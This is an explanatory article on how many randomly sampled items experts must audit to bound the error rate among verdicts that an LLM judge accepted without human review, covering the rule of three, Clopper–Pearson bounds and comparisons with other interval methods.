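# How many items to audit: bounding rare error rates among items accepted without review

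## What does an audit of accepted items measure?

In an audit of accepted items, human experts check a random sample of the decisions that an automated system made without human review. They do this to find an upper bound on the share of all such decisions that are wrong.

An audit is needed wherever a model does most of a labelling or grading job and people do the rest. The model, often a large language model acting as a judge, gives each item a verdict (such as "this video breaks the rules" or "this answer is correct") and a confidence score. Verdicts with scores above a chosen threshold are accepted without review, and the rest go to a person or sometimes to a stronger, more expensive model. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, describes this routing by confidence as the dominant way of dividing annotation work between language models and people.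 *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at TikTok that accepts highly confident labels directly and sends the rest to a human annotator. The system cut human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the kind of content. This routing saves labour because nobody looks at the accepted items, so there is no later step at which someone would notice a mistake in them.

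Suppose a judge model processes 100,000 items, accepts its own verdict on 80,000 (the *accepted pool*) and sends the other 20,000 (the *escalated items*) to human reviewers. The accepted pool has N items, of which an unknown number M are wrong, so its *error rate* is p = M/N. The pipeline's owner wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below a *target rate* t of 0.5%. Since 0.5% of 80,000 is 400, the claim is that M is at most 399. To test it, experts draw n items at random from the pool, judge each one afresh, and count the number k that are wrong.

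### Pool rate, dataset rate and share of errors caught

The error rate p covers only the accepted items. Research on automatic labelling uses the same quantity. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) defines "auto-labeling error" over the items that the machine labelled, and defines coverage, the share of all items that the machine labelled, separately.

A judge's general accuracy is a poor guide to p. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge model that returns a probability for every possible verdict. JEV was right on 88.6% of 4,850 benchmark items, but on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its top probability was at least 0.9. The pipeline sent the other 1,106 items to a stronger model, not to people. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a seemingly bad model can label a reasonable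 chunk of a dataset accurately. It also found that guaranteeing this accuracy can require a prohibitive amount of human-labelled data.

Multiplying p by the pool's share of the dataset gives the share of the whole dataset that is wrong and unreviewed. In the example that is 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4%, which is the same 400 items divided by 100,000 instead of 80,000. The two figures are close here only because the judge accepts most items. A more cautious pipeline that accepted 10,000 items and got 400 of them wrong would also leave unreviewed errors in 0.4% of the dataset, but 4% of its accepted verdicts would be wrong.

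The share of all errors that reach a reviewer is another matter again, because it depends on how many of the judge's provisional verdicts were wrong among the escalated items. The error rate in the pool can stay fixed while this share takes almost any value:

| Wrong in the accepted pool | Wrong among the escalated items | Error rate in the pool | Wrong and unreviewed, share of dataset | Share of all errors that reach a reviewer |
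|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 400 | 3,600 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 1,200 | 6,800 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 85% |

In the top row, the accepted pool's error rate is at the target, but four in five errors go unreviewed. The judge there is accurate throughout, and its confidence score doesn't help find its few mistakes. In the bottom row, reviewers see 85% of the errors, but the pool's error rate is three times the target.

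Real judges show both patterns. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers, Li and colleagues found that 46 of the 1,404 verdicts to which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong. That is an error rate of 3.3%, yet those 46 verdicts made up 53% of the model's errors on the benchmark. On the harder JudgeBench, 9 of JEV's 138 confident verdicts (6.5%) were wrong, but they made up 12% of its errors. A pipeline owner can also report the same system as "85% of errors escalated" or "2% of accepted verdicts wrong". JEV's main test policy escalated 31.5% of 1,610 answer pairs, which contained 85% of its errors, and the remaining errors work out to roughly 2% of the verdicts it accepted.

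An audit of the accepted pool bounds p, and hence the dataset's error rate, since the owner knows exactly what share of the dataset the pool makes up. Bounding the share of errors caught also requires the total number of errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work through this problem in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, for filters that choose which documents people will read. If 1% of all documents are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones amount to at most 0.5% of the collection, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant documents. In the running example, reviewers supply most of the total because they check every escalated item. If they find 3,600 wrong verdicts and the audit bounds the errors in the pool below 400, more than 90% of the errors reached a reviewer.

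### Why labels on escalated items cannot certify the pool

No method can replace the audit by estimating p from the 20,000 items already reviewed, unless the owner makes further assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a short proof.

Their setting is slightly different. A filter selects items for review, such as documents in a lawsuit or studies for a systematic review, and nobody reads what the filter excludes. They ask how many relevant items remain among the excluded ones. In a judge pipeline, the selected items correspond to escalated items, the excluded items to accepted items, and the relevant items to wrong items. The argument still applies because it relies only on the facts that labels exist on just one side of the split and that an unlabeled item could turn out either way.

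A complete answer key would record, for each of the 100,000 items, whether the judge's verdict is wrong. An altered key could agree with it on all 20,000 escalated items but mark the verdicts on all 80,000 accepted items as wrong. The data the owner can observe (the items, verdicts, confidence scores and reviewers' labels) are the same under both keys, so any procedure that computes an upper bound on p from those data returns the same bound under both, or the same distribution of bounds if it uses random numbers. Under the altered key p is 100%, so a procedure that is valid at 95% confidence must return 100% at least 95% of the time. It must therefore return 100% just as often under the original key, even if that key records no wrong verdicts among the accepted items.

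A much milder alteration causes the same problem, so the argument doesn't depend on a judge that gets every confident item wrong, which no working judge does. Suppose 80 items in the pool are wrong under the original key and 800 under the altered one. The error rate rises from 0.1%, well below the target, to 1%, twice the target, but the observations stay the same. To prefer one key over the other, the owner has to assume something about how the judge behaves on accepted items, which is what is in question.

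Statisticians call this situation the selective labels problem. In the standard example, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that data cannot settle such a question without assumptions such as monotonicity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that together would be enough to determine an exact answer. Among items with the same recorded features, the labelled and the unlabelled must be alike (conditional missingness at random), and every kind of item must have some real chance of receiving a label (strict overlap). A hard confidence threshold violates strict overlap, since items above it have no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert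 consistency* (2018) describes a related problem in human screening, where the usual corrections become unreliable if experts all decide the same way. Unlike a bail court, a pipeline owner can still get the missing labels, because the accepted items are still available and an expert can review any of them.

There is decent evidence that errors tend to become rarer as confidence rises. JEV was right on 55.1% of the items where its top probability was below 0.6 and on 97.8% of those where it was 1. If we assume this pattern holds, the accepted pool is at least no worse than the escalated items. But 32.3% of JEV's verdicts below the 0.9 threshold were wrong, so the assumption only caps the pool's error rate at 32.3%, which is far too high to certify 0.5%. The tendency is also weaker on some material. Li and colleagues tested pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately, and JEV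 got 26 of 151 verdicts wrong at probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, against 7 of 136 when the two answers shared a style. On free-form answers with no reference text, its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

Checking the accepted pool with a second model instead would be cheap, but models tend to make the same confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of JEV's most confident errors and found that the median verdict of three other language models repeated the wrong answer on 82 of them. In the tests by Li and colleagues, JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where JEV's probability was 1. Some of that agreement probably reflects mistakes in the benchmarks' own answers. On one benchmark, human checkers found that the evidence did not support the labels on 24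 of 26 items that both models "missed". Even so, a second judge that agrees with the first on nearly every item in the pool gives little independent evidence about the pool.

### What a random draw adds

In a simple random sample, every group of n items in the pool has the same chance of being chosen. The owner freezes the list of 80,000 accepted items and uses a random number generator to pick n of them. Each accepted item then has a known chance, n/N, of receiving an expert label, whereas without the audit it would have none because its score passed the threshold.

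Kim (2026) builds on the same idea in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, which describes a study design where a model rates every item and experts rate a subsample. Because the investigator sets the selection probabilities, conclusions about the expert ratings remain valid even if the model predicts them badly. Kim contrasts this with the common practice of measuring agreement between experts and the model on whatever items are convenient, then dropping the experts. In one study that Kim cites, agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication (on a scale where 1 is perfect), so a convenient selection of items could have made the same judge look very good or very poor.

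Experts should draw the audit sample from the accepted items, not the whole dataset. If they sampled 1,000 items from all 100,000, about 200 would be escalated items that reviewers see anyway. Some pipelines already combine escalation with random checks. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a pipeline for extracting information from clinical trial protocols in which human experts receive the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of data elements for quality control.

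Once the draw is random, the count of errors follows a known law. If a share p of the pool is wrong, each draw hits a wrong item with probability p, and the chance of finding exactly k errors in n draws is the binomial probability

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Take an audit of 200 items from a pool that sits exactly at the target, p = 0.5%. The chance of no errors is 0.995^200, or 36.7%. The chance of exactly one is 36.9%, and of two or more, 26.4%. More than a third of such audits would come back clean although the pool fails the owner's claim, so a clean audit of 200 is weak evidence.

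The only randomness in this calculation comes from which items are drawn. Each verdict in the pool is already right or wrong, so the formula applies regardless of why the judge erred or whether its errors cluster in one topic or language. The formula assumes drawing with replacement, where the same item could come up twice, but for small samples from a pool of 80,000 the result is close to that of drawing without replacement.

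The calculation requires a fixed pipeline, a random draw, and correct audit labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say the owner must settle the pipeline and the audit plan before anyone looks at the audit labels, because an owner who moves the threshold in response to those labels can no longer use them to certify the result. They also assume that auditors make no mistakes, which is optimistic, because an auditor who overlooks a wrong item makes the pool look cleaner than it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that random sampling is easy to write down mathematically but hard to satisfy and verify in practice. For example, the sample is no longer random if auditors skip items that take too long to read.

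### What 95% confidence means

An audit gives an *upper bound*, the highest error rate that it does not rule out at the chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, an audit rules out a rate if a pool with that rate would produce as few errors as the audit found, or fewer, less than 5% of the time. The audit supports the owner's claim if the upper bound is below 0.5%.

The confidence level, 1 − δ, describes how often this method works. If experts audited the same pool many times, each time with a fresh random draw, the upper bound would be at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of the audits. The permitted failure probability, δ, is 5% and covers the audits in which the draw contains so few errors that the bound is too low. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which has a 95% success rate, from any single interval it produces, which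 is fixed and either contains the true value or does not.

A passed audit therefore does not mean that this pool has a 95% probability of being good. This misreading is widespread. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistics, found it even among people with long experience and substantial education.

The probability that a pool is good after it passes an audit depends partly on how common good pools were beforehand, which the audit does not measure. Suppose a company audits 1,000 pools. Each bad pool has an error rate of 0.5% and a 5% chance of passing, while each good pool has a much lower error rate and a 50% chance of passing. If 900 of the pools are good, about 450 good pools and 5 bad ones pass, so about 1% of the passing pools are bad. If only 100 are good, about 50 good pools and 45 bad ones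 pass, so nearly half of the passing pools are bad. The audit and its 95% confidence level are the same in both cases.

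## How many audited items are enough if none is wrong?

A *zero-error audit* passes only if no audited item is wrong. Such an audit needs 598 randomly drawn items to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 0.5% of the accepted items are wrong. No smaller audit can support the claim at that confidence, because finding no errors is the best result an audit can have.

### Deriving the sample size

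If the pool's error rate is exactly the target rate t, the binomial formula with k = 0 gives the chance that all n audited items are correct:

(1 − t)^n.

If the pool is worse than t, a clean audit is less likely still. The expression is therefore the highest chance of passing that any pool at or above the target can have. The owner wants this chance to be at most δ, the permitted failure probability:

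(1 − t)^n ≤ δ.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − t) ≤ ln δ. Both logarithms are negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − t).

In the running example t is 0.005 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 0.05 = −2.9957 and ln 0.995 = −0.0050125, n must be at least 597.65, which rounds up to 598. If the pool's error rate is exactly at the target, the chance that every audited item is clean is 5.02% for 597 items and 4.99% for 598.

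Solving the same equation for t gives the upper bound after a clean audit of any size:

1 − δ^(1/n).

After 598 clean items, the bound is 0.4997%, or 399.8 of the 80,000 items. The number of wrong items M is a whole number, so it is at most 399, as the owner wants to claim. After 200 clean items, the bound would be 1.49%, which allows up to 1,189 wrong items.

### What a stricter claim costs

| Target rate | Wrong items in a pool of 80,000 at that rate | Clean items needed, 95% confidence | Clean items needed, 99% confidence |
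|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 800 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These sizes assume that items are drawn with replacement. The audits in the last row would cover more than a third of the pool, and they would be smaller if items were drawn without replacement.

The required audit size depends far more on the target error rate than on the confidence level. A target ten times stricter needs an audit about ten times as large, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about half. The sample size n depends on δ only through its logarithm, but it is almost proportional to 1/t because ln(1 − t) is close to −t when t is small. If the owner doubled the audit to 1,196 items and all were correct, the result would support the 0.5% target at 99.75% confidence. At 95% confidence,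 the same audit would only lower the bound to 0.25%.

If an expert needs two minutes per item, 598 items take about 20 hours, 2,995 take about 100 hours and 29,956 take about 1,000 hours. Raising the confidence level to 99% in the running example would add less than 11 hours. An owner who is unsure which confidence level and error rate to choose can therefore set a high confidence level without adding much work, but has good reason to be cautious about promising a lower error rate. For error rates below one in ten thousand, a random audit soon takes too much expert time to be practical.

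### The rule of three

For small t, ln(1 − t) is nearly −t, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3. The audit size at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/t, and the upper bound on the error rate after n clean items is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a target of 0.5%, it gives 600 items, two more than the exact formula.

At 99% confidence the constant is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which gives 920 items for a 0.5% target instead of the exact 919. Because 4.6 is rounded down, it gives too few items at very low targets, such as 46,000 instead of 46,050 at 0.01%.

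The rule became popular in medicine, where doctors often have to interpret a record with no adverse events. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The 1983 article uses the example of contrast agents, which radiologists inject to make tissue show up on a scan. An established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule puts the upper bound for the new agent at 3/167, or 1.8%, about twelve times the known risk of the established agent. Showing that the new agent is safer would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

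Surgeons had the same problem with keyhole surgery in the 1990s, when many reported series of operations without a death or even a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds for the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations across the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice based on a single series.

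Jovanovic and Levy gave the rule a Bayesian form in 1997. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the audit, and updates it with the audit result. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at first, then after n clean items the true rate has a 95% probability of being at most about 3/(n + 1). Under this prior the running example needs 597 clean items, one fewer than before. Jovanovic and Levy also considered more optimistic priors, for which the bound is 3/(n + b). The prior in effect counts as b clean items, and b grows as the prior favours low rates more strongly. With b = 300, an owner who is 78% sure beforehand that the pool meets the target would need to audit only 298 items.

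People disagree about whether to allow this. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use everything they know. For the contrast agent, their prior, centred on the old agent's risk, lowered the 95% figure after 167 clean patients from 1.8% to 0.11%. But they also found that the answer depends heavily on the prior when no events have occurred. Even priors meant to express ignorance could give 95% figures from almost zero to 1.8% for those 167 patients. This is a good reason to keep to 598 items when the audit has to convince a sceptical customer or regulator, who has no reason to accept 300 clean items that nobody checked.

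### Where the approximations go wrong

The rule of three is poor in small samples:

| Clean items | Exact upper bound (95%) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 80 | 3.68% | 3.75% |
| 598 | 0.4997% | 0.5017% |

The approximation always overstates the bound, so it never makes an audit too small. In a letter about the paper by Winkler and colleagues, Browne (2002) calculated that the excess is 20% or more with fewer than nine observations and still over 2% with 80. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is much closer but can be slightly too low. Winkler and colleagues replied that anyone with a computer can use the exact formula, and pointed out that Browne had misstated it by writing 0.95 instead of 0.05.

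Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023), in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, suggest an exponential version of the rule of three. If none of n audited items is wrong, it puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1 − e^(−3/n). For 20 items this gives 13.93%, compared with an exact bound of 13.91%, and it never falls below the exact bound.

Other approximations understate the bound and can certify a pool that should fail. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a medical system that certifies a group of automatically accepted cases if at least 95% of its diagnoses are right, with 95% confidence. After m cases without a misdiagnosis, the system puts the lower bound on the share that is right at m/(m + z²), where z is 1.6449. This is the Wilson score formula, a common approximation,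 and it requires 52 clean cases instead of the 59 required by the exact formula. A group in which 5% of diagnoses are wrong would produce 52 clean cases 6.9% of the time, so the risk of certifying it is above the stated 5%. In the running example, the Wilson formula would require 539 items instead of 598, and a pool with an error rate exactly at the target would pass 6.7% of the time.

The clinical paper also includes a more lenient comparison with z = 1, which needs only 19 clean cases. A group with 5% wrong diagnoses would pass that test 38% of the time.

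### Success runs in engineering

Engineers use the same calculation to show that a product is reliable. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) defines a success run as a series of n independent tests without failure. If R is the reliability that the engineer wants to demonstrate (the share of units that work) and C is the confidence level, the required number of tests follows from

R^n = 1 − C.

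Since R is 1 − t and 1 − C is δ, this is the audit equation in other symbols. Jose (2023), in a column for the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, gives the two standard cases. A run of 22 successes shows 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and a run of 59 shows 95% reliability at 95% confidence. The table above also gives 59 as the audit size for a 5% target.

*Sample size required for no failures*, a page in the documentation of the Python library reliability, gives the example of a batch of LEDs that must survive a million on/off cycles. Showing 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence requires 2,995 LEDs to complete the test without a failure. An engineer can reduce that number to 999 by running each LED for three times as many cycles, assuming its risk of failing does not change with age. Auditors cannot reduce their sample this way, because reading the same verdict three times provides no information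 about other verdicts.

*Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a textbook chapter, describes these tests as quicker and cheaper than the usual kind, but notes that a single failure can ruin the demonstration. In a zero-error audit, one wrong item among the 598 likewise leaves the 0.5% claim unproven, and a sample from a pool that meets the target can easily contain one.

### Uses on AI systems

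Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, apply the formula to software that flags text as machine-written. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human-written documents, an auditor must run it on 2,995 such documents and see no false alert. The number is the same as for the LEDs because both targets are 0.1%. Mandap and colleagues warn that documents by the same author may not be independent observations. Their paper is theoretical and reports no audit of a real detector.

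*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to policies that software learned by trial and error in a simulation. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to bound the harm rate at 1% if none produces harmful output, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. If a model produced no harmful output on all 520, the upper bound would be 0.57%. But Kaur adds that test prompts must also represent what real users will ask, which no sample size can guarantee. An audit of accepted items avoids this problem if its claim covers only the pool that was sampled. The audit of 598 items does not bound the error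 rate among next month's items, which may be harder.

### Why zero errors found does not mean a rate near zero

A clean audit of 598 items rules out 400 or more wrong items in the pool at 95% confidence. It doesn't show that the pool contains hardly any errors, because 30% of such audits would also find none in a pool with 160 wrong items, or 0.2%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule of three by saying that if none of n patients had a reaction, it would still be quite possible for three of the next n to have one. Likewise, a second audit of 598 items could find three errors without contradicting the first.

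*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) applies this point in its acceptance rules for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software is accepted only if the upper bound on its rate of critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, is low enough. That bound stays above zero even when a test finds no critical errors.

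A clean audit is especially poor at distinguishing between low error rates. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it is little evidence of which model was tested. In the accepted pool, these rates correspond to 80 and 40 wrong items. An audit of 598 items would find no errors 55% of the time if 80 were wrong and 74% of the time if 40 were.

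An owner may want a best estimate as well as a bound. The share of audited items that were wrong is zero, but hardly anyone would believe that as an estimate for the pool. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which gives 0.067% after 598 clean items, or about 54 wrong items in the pool. The Bayesian average under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible is 1/(n + 2), or about 133 wrong items. Both estimates use the same audit, so they differ only because their formulas rest on different assumptions. The audit supports the claim of at most 399 wrong items much better than it supports either estimate.

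The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound as the likely rate. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her, so the rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. If that bound was the actual rate, the chance that she had the disorder was just under 2%, whereas a rate of zero made it 100%. Winkler and colleagues settled on an average rate of 1 in 14,000, based partly on what medical experts told them about the test, which gave a chance of 5.3%. The upper bound was cautious about the test's error rate, but using it made the baby's risk almost three times smaller than this estimate.

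## What can be claimed if the audit finds errors?

An audit that finds errors still gives an upper bound on the pool's error rate, but a higher one. If one of the 598 audited items is wrong, the 95% bound rises from 0.4997% to 0.79%, which allows up to 632 wrong items in the pool of 80,000. The owner can no longer claim that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. An audit that allows for one error needs 947 items to support that claim.

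Both figures come from the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which extends the zero-error formula to any number of errors. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published it in 1934.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose an audit of n items finds k errors. The higher the pool's error rate, the less likely the audit was to find so few. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the error rate at which the probability of finding k or fewer errors is exactly δ:

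Σ C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

(If every audited item is wrong, the bound is 100%.) For k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-error formula again. For one error in 598 items the equation is

(1 − U)^598 + 598 · U · (1 − U)^597 = 0.05,

and a computer finds the solution, U = 0.791%. A pool with that error rate would produce no errors in 0.87% of audits and exactly one in 4.13%, which add up to 5%.

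Software usually computes U from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. U is the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For k = 1, n = 598 and δ = 0.05, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 597) returns 0.00791. To see why this works, suppose each audited item gets a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and counts as wrong if its number is below p. The count of wrong items is then binomial, as in a real audit. It is k or less exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p, and that number follows Beta(k + 1, n − k). The probability of k or fewer errors is therefore the probability that this beta variable exceeds p, which equals δ when p is the (1 − δ) quantile.

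### Why the bound holds at least 95% of the time

The bound U fails if it is below the pool's true error rate p. The probability of finding k or fewer errors is δ at rate U and falls as the error rate rises, so if U is below p, that probability is less than δ at rate p. Let k* be the largest count for which the probability of finding that many errors or fewer at rate p is below δ. The bound fails exactly when the audit finds k* errors or fewer, so it fails with probability below δ. If there is no such count, the bound never fails.

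*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses essentially this proof to bound how often a language-model judge fails on a selected set of cases. Machine learning researchers also call the bound binomial tail inversion. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, describe it as "essentially perfectly tight" because its derivation involves no approximation. They add that it holds for one classifier at a time, not for every classifier a researcher might have picked.

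Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that the bound's actual coverage can be higher than 95%, and that the word "exact", which many statisticians use for the bound, refers to the binomial probabilities in its formula. In audits of 598 items, the bound is never too low if the pool's true error rate is below 0.4997%, because even an audit that finds no errors gives a bound of 0.4997%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the bound is too low in 5.0% of audits, and if it is 0.7%, in only 1.5%. Just above 0.791%, the share rises back to 5%, because an audit that finds one error then also gives a bound that is too low.

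### A shortcut for small numbers of errors

When errors are rare and the audit is large, the number of errors found depends almost entirely on the expected number, λ = np. It approximately follows the Poisson distribution, and the bound is about λ/n, where λ solves

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!) = δ.

At 95% confidence this gives one constant for each number of errors, starting with the 3 in the rule of three:

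| Errors found | Upper bound (95%), approximate | Exact bound for 598 items | Wrong items allowed in the pool | Items needed to certify 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.4997% | 399 | 598 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.79% | 632 | 947 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1.05% | 839 | 1,258 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1.29% | 1,033 | 1,549 |
| 4 | 9.15/n | 1.52% | 1,219 | 1,829 |

Allowing for one error adds 349 items to the audit, or nearly 12 hours of expert time at two minutes per item. Allowing for a second adds 311 more, and a third adds another 291. Even in the largest of these audits, which allows four errors in 1,829 items, the share of audited items that are wrong can be at most 0.22%, well below the target.

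If the owner fixes the audit size before the draw, the bound is valid however many errors the audit finds. An audit of 947 items gives a bound of 0.32% if it finds no errors and just under 0.5% if it finds one. An owner who finds one error in 598 items can't add 349 more and treat the result as a planned audit of 947.

An audit can fail to support the claim without showing that the pool is bad. One error in 598 items is a sample error rate of 0.17%, a third of the target rate. To show with 95% confidence that the pool's error rate is above 0.5%, the owner would need to find at least seven errors in 598 items. An audit of this size that finds between one and six errors supports neither claim.

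The lower Clopper–Pearson bound is the δ quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses it to check whether a change to an AI agent has really improved its results, where the risk is overstating success. For one error in 598 items, the lower bound is 0.0086%, or at least 7 wrong items in the pool. If the audit finds no errors, the lower bound is zero.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a major limitation that, when harmful outputs are rare, a lower bound above zero can require an exceedingly large sample. This affects anyone who needs to know the actual rate, but not an owner who only wants to claim that errors are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and 2,000 runs of each version typically produce no failures.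 By the rule of three, that puts both failure rates below about 0.15%, but determining whether fine-tuning made failures rarer would take a few hundred thousand runs in total.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Most statistical software reports a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of failure for each of its limits, lower and upper. Since −ln 0.025 is 3.69, the upper limit after n clean items is about 3.69/n instead of 3.00/n. For 598 clean items that is 0.61%, so an owner who needs a limit below 0.5% and uses the software's figure would wrongly conclude that the audit was too small. Getting the two-sided limit below 0.5% would take 736 clean items.

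The owner's claim is wrong only if the true error rate is higher than stated, so the audit needs only an upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. With software that reports two-sided intervals, the upper limit of a 90% interval gives the one-sided 95% bound. The example code in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) computes two-sided intervals with the Python library SciPy and would need this change for an audit.

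The 97.5% bound is useful when the owner wants to make two claims from one audit, for example about all errors and about serious errors. Lonkar warns that several separate 95% bounds do not give a joint 95% guarantee, and suggests dividing the permitted failure probability between them. Suppose 598 audited items contain one minor error and no serious ones. If each claim is allowed a 2.5% failure probability, the bound is 0.93% for all errors and 0.61% for serious errors. The owner has to define "serious" before the audit, because it is tempting to call an error minor after finding it.

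### How other methods compare

Several other methods give smaller bounds from the same audit, and some are too small. All bounds in the table are one-sided 95% bounds. The last column gives the chance that a pool with an error rate of exactly 0.5% shows no errors in an audit of the size each method requires. This chance should be at most 5%.

| Method | Bound for 598 items, no errors | Bound for 598 items, one error | Clean items needed for 0.5% | Chance that a pool at 0.5% passes |
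|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.44% | 1 | 99.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.32% | 0.65% | 383 | 14.7% |
| Mid-P | 0.38% | 0.69% | 460 | 10.0% |
| Wilson | 0.45% | 0.75% | 539 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.4989% | 0.789% | 597 | 5.02% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.4997% | 0.791% | 598 | 4.99% |
| Hoeffding | 5.0% | 5.2% | 59,915 | almost 0% |

The *normal approximation*, also called the Wald interval, is the textbook method. It takes the observed error rate p̂ = k/n and adds a margin of 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to get an upper bound. If the audit finds no errors, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the upper bound is zero even if only one item was audited. With one error in 598 items, the upper bound is 0.44% and the method would still certify the pool. But a pool with an error rate of 0.5% has a 20% chance of producing at most one error in 598 items, so the method would certify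 such a pool four times as often as the permitted 5%.

The *Wilson* method calculates the margin from the error rate being tested instead of the observed rate, so the margin isn't zero when the audit finds no errors. The method still relies on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of errors is small.

The *mid-P* method uses the same equation as Clopper–Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed number of errors. For a clean audit the equation becomes ½ · (1 − U)^n = δ, which is the exact formula with δ doubled. An owner who asks for 95% confidence after a clean audit therefore gets 90%. The *Jeffreys* bound is the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). It comes from a Bayesian prior that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and is lower than the mid-P bound here.

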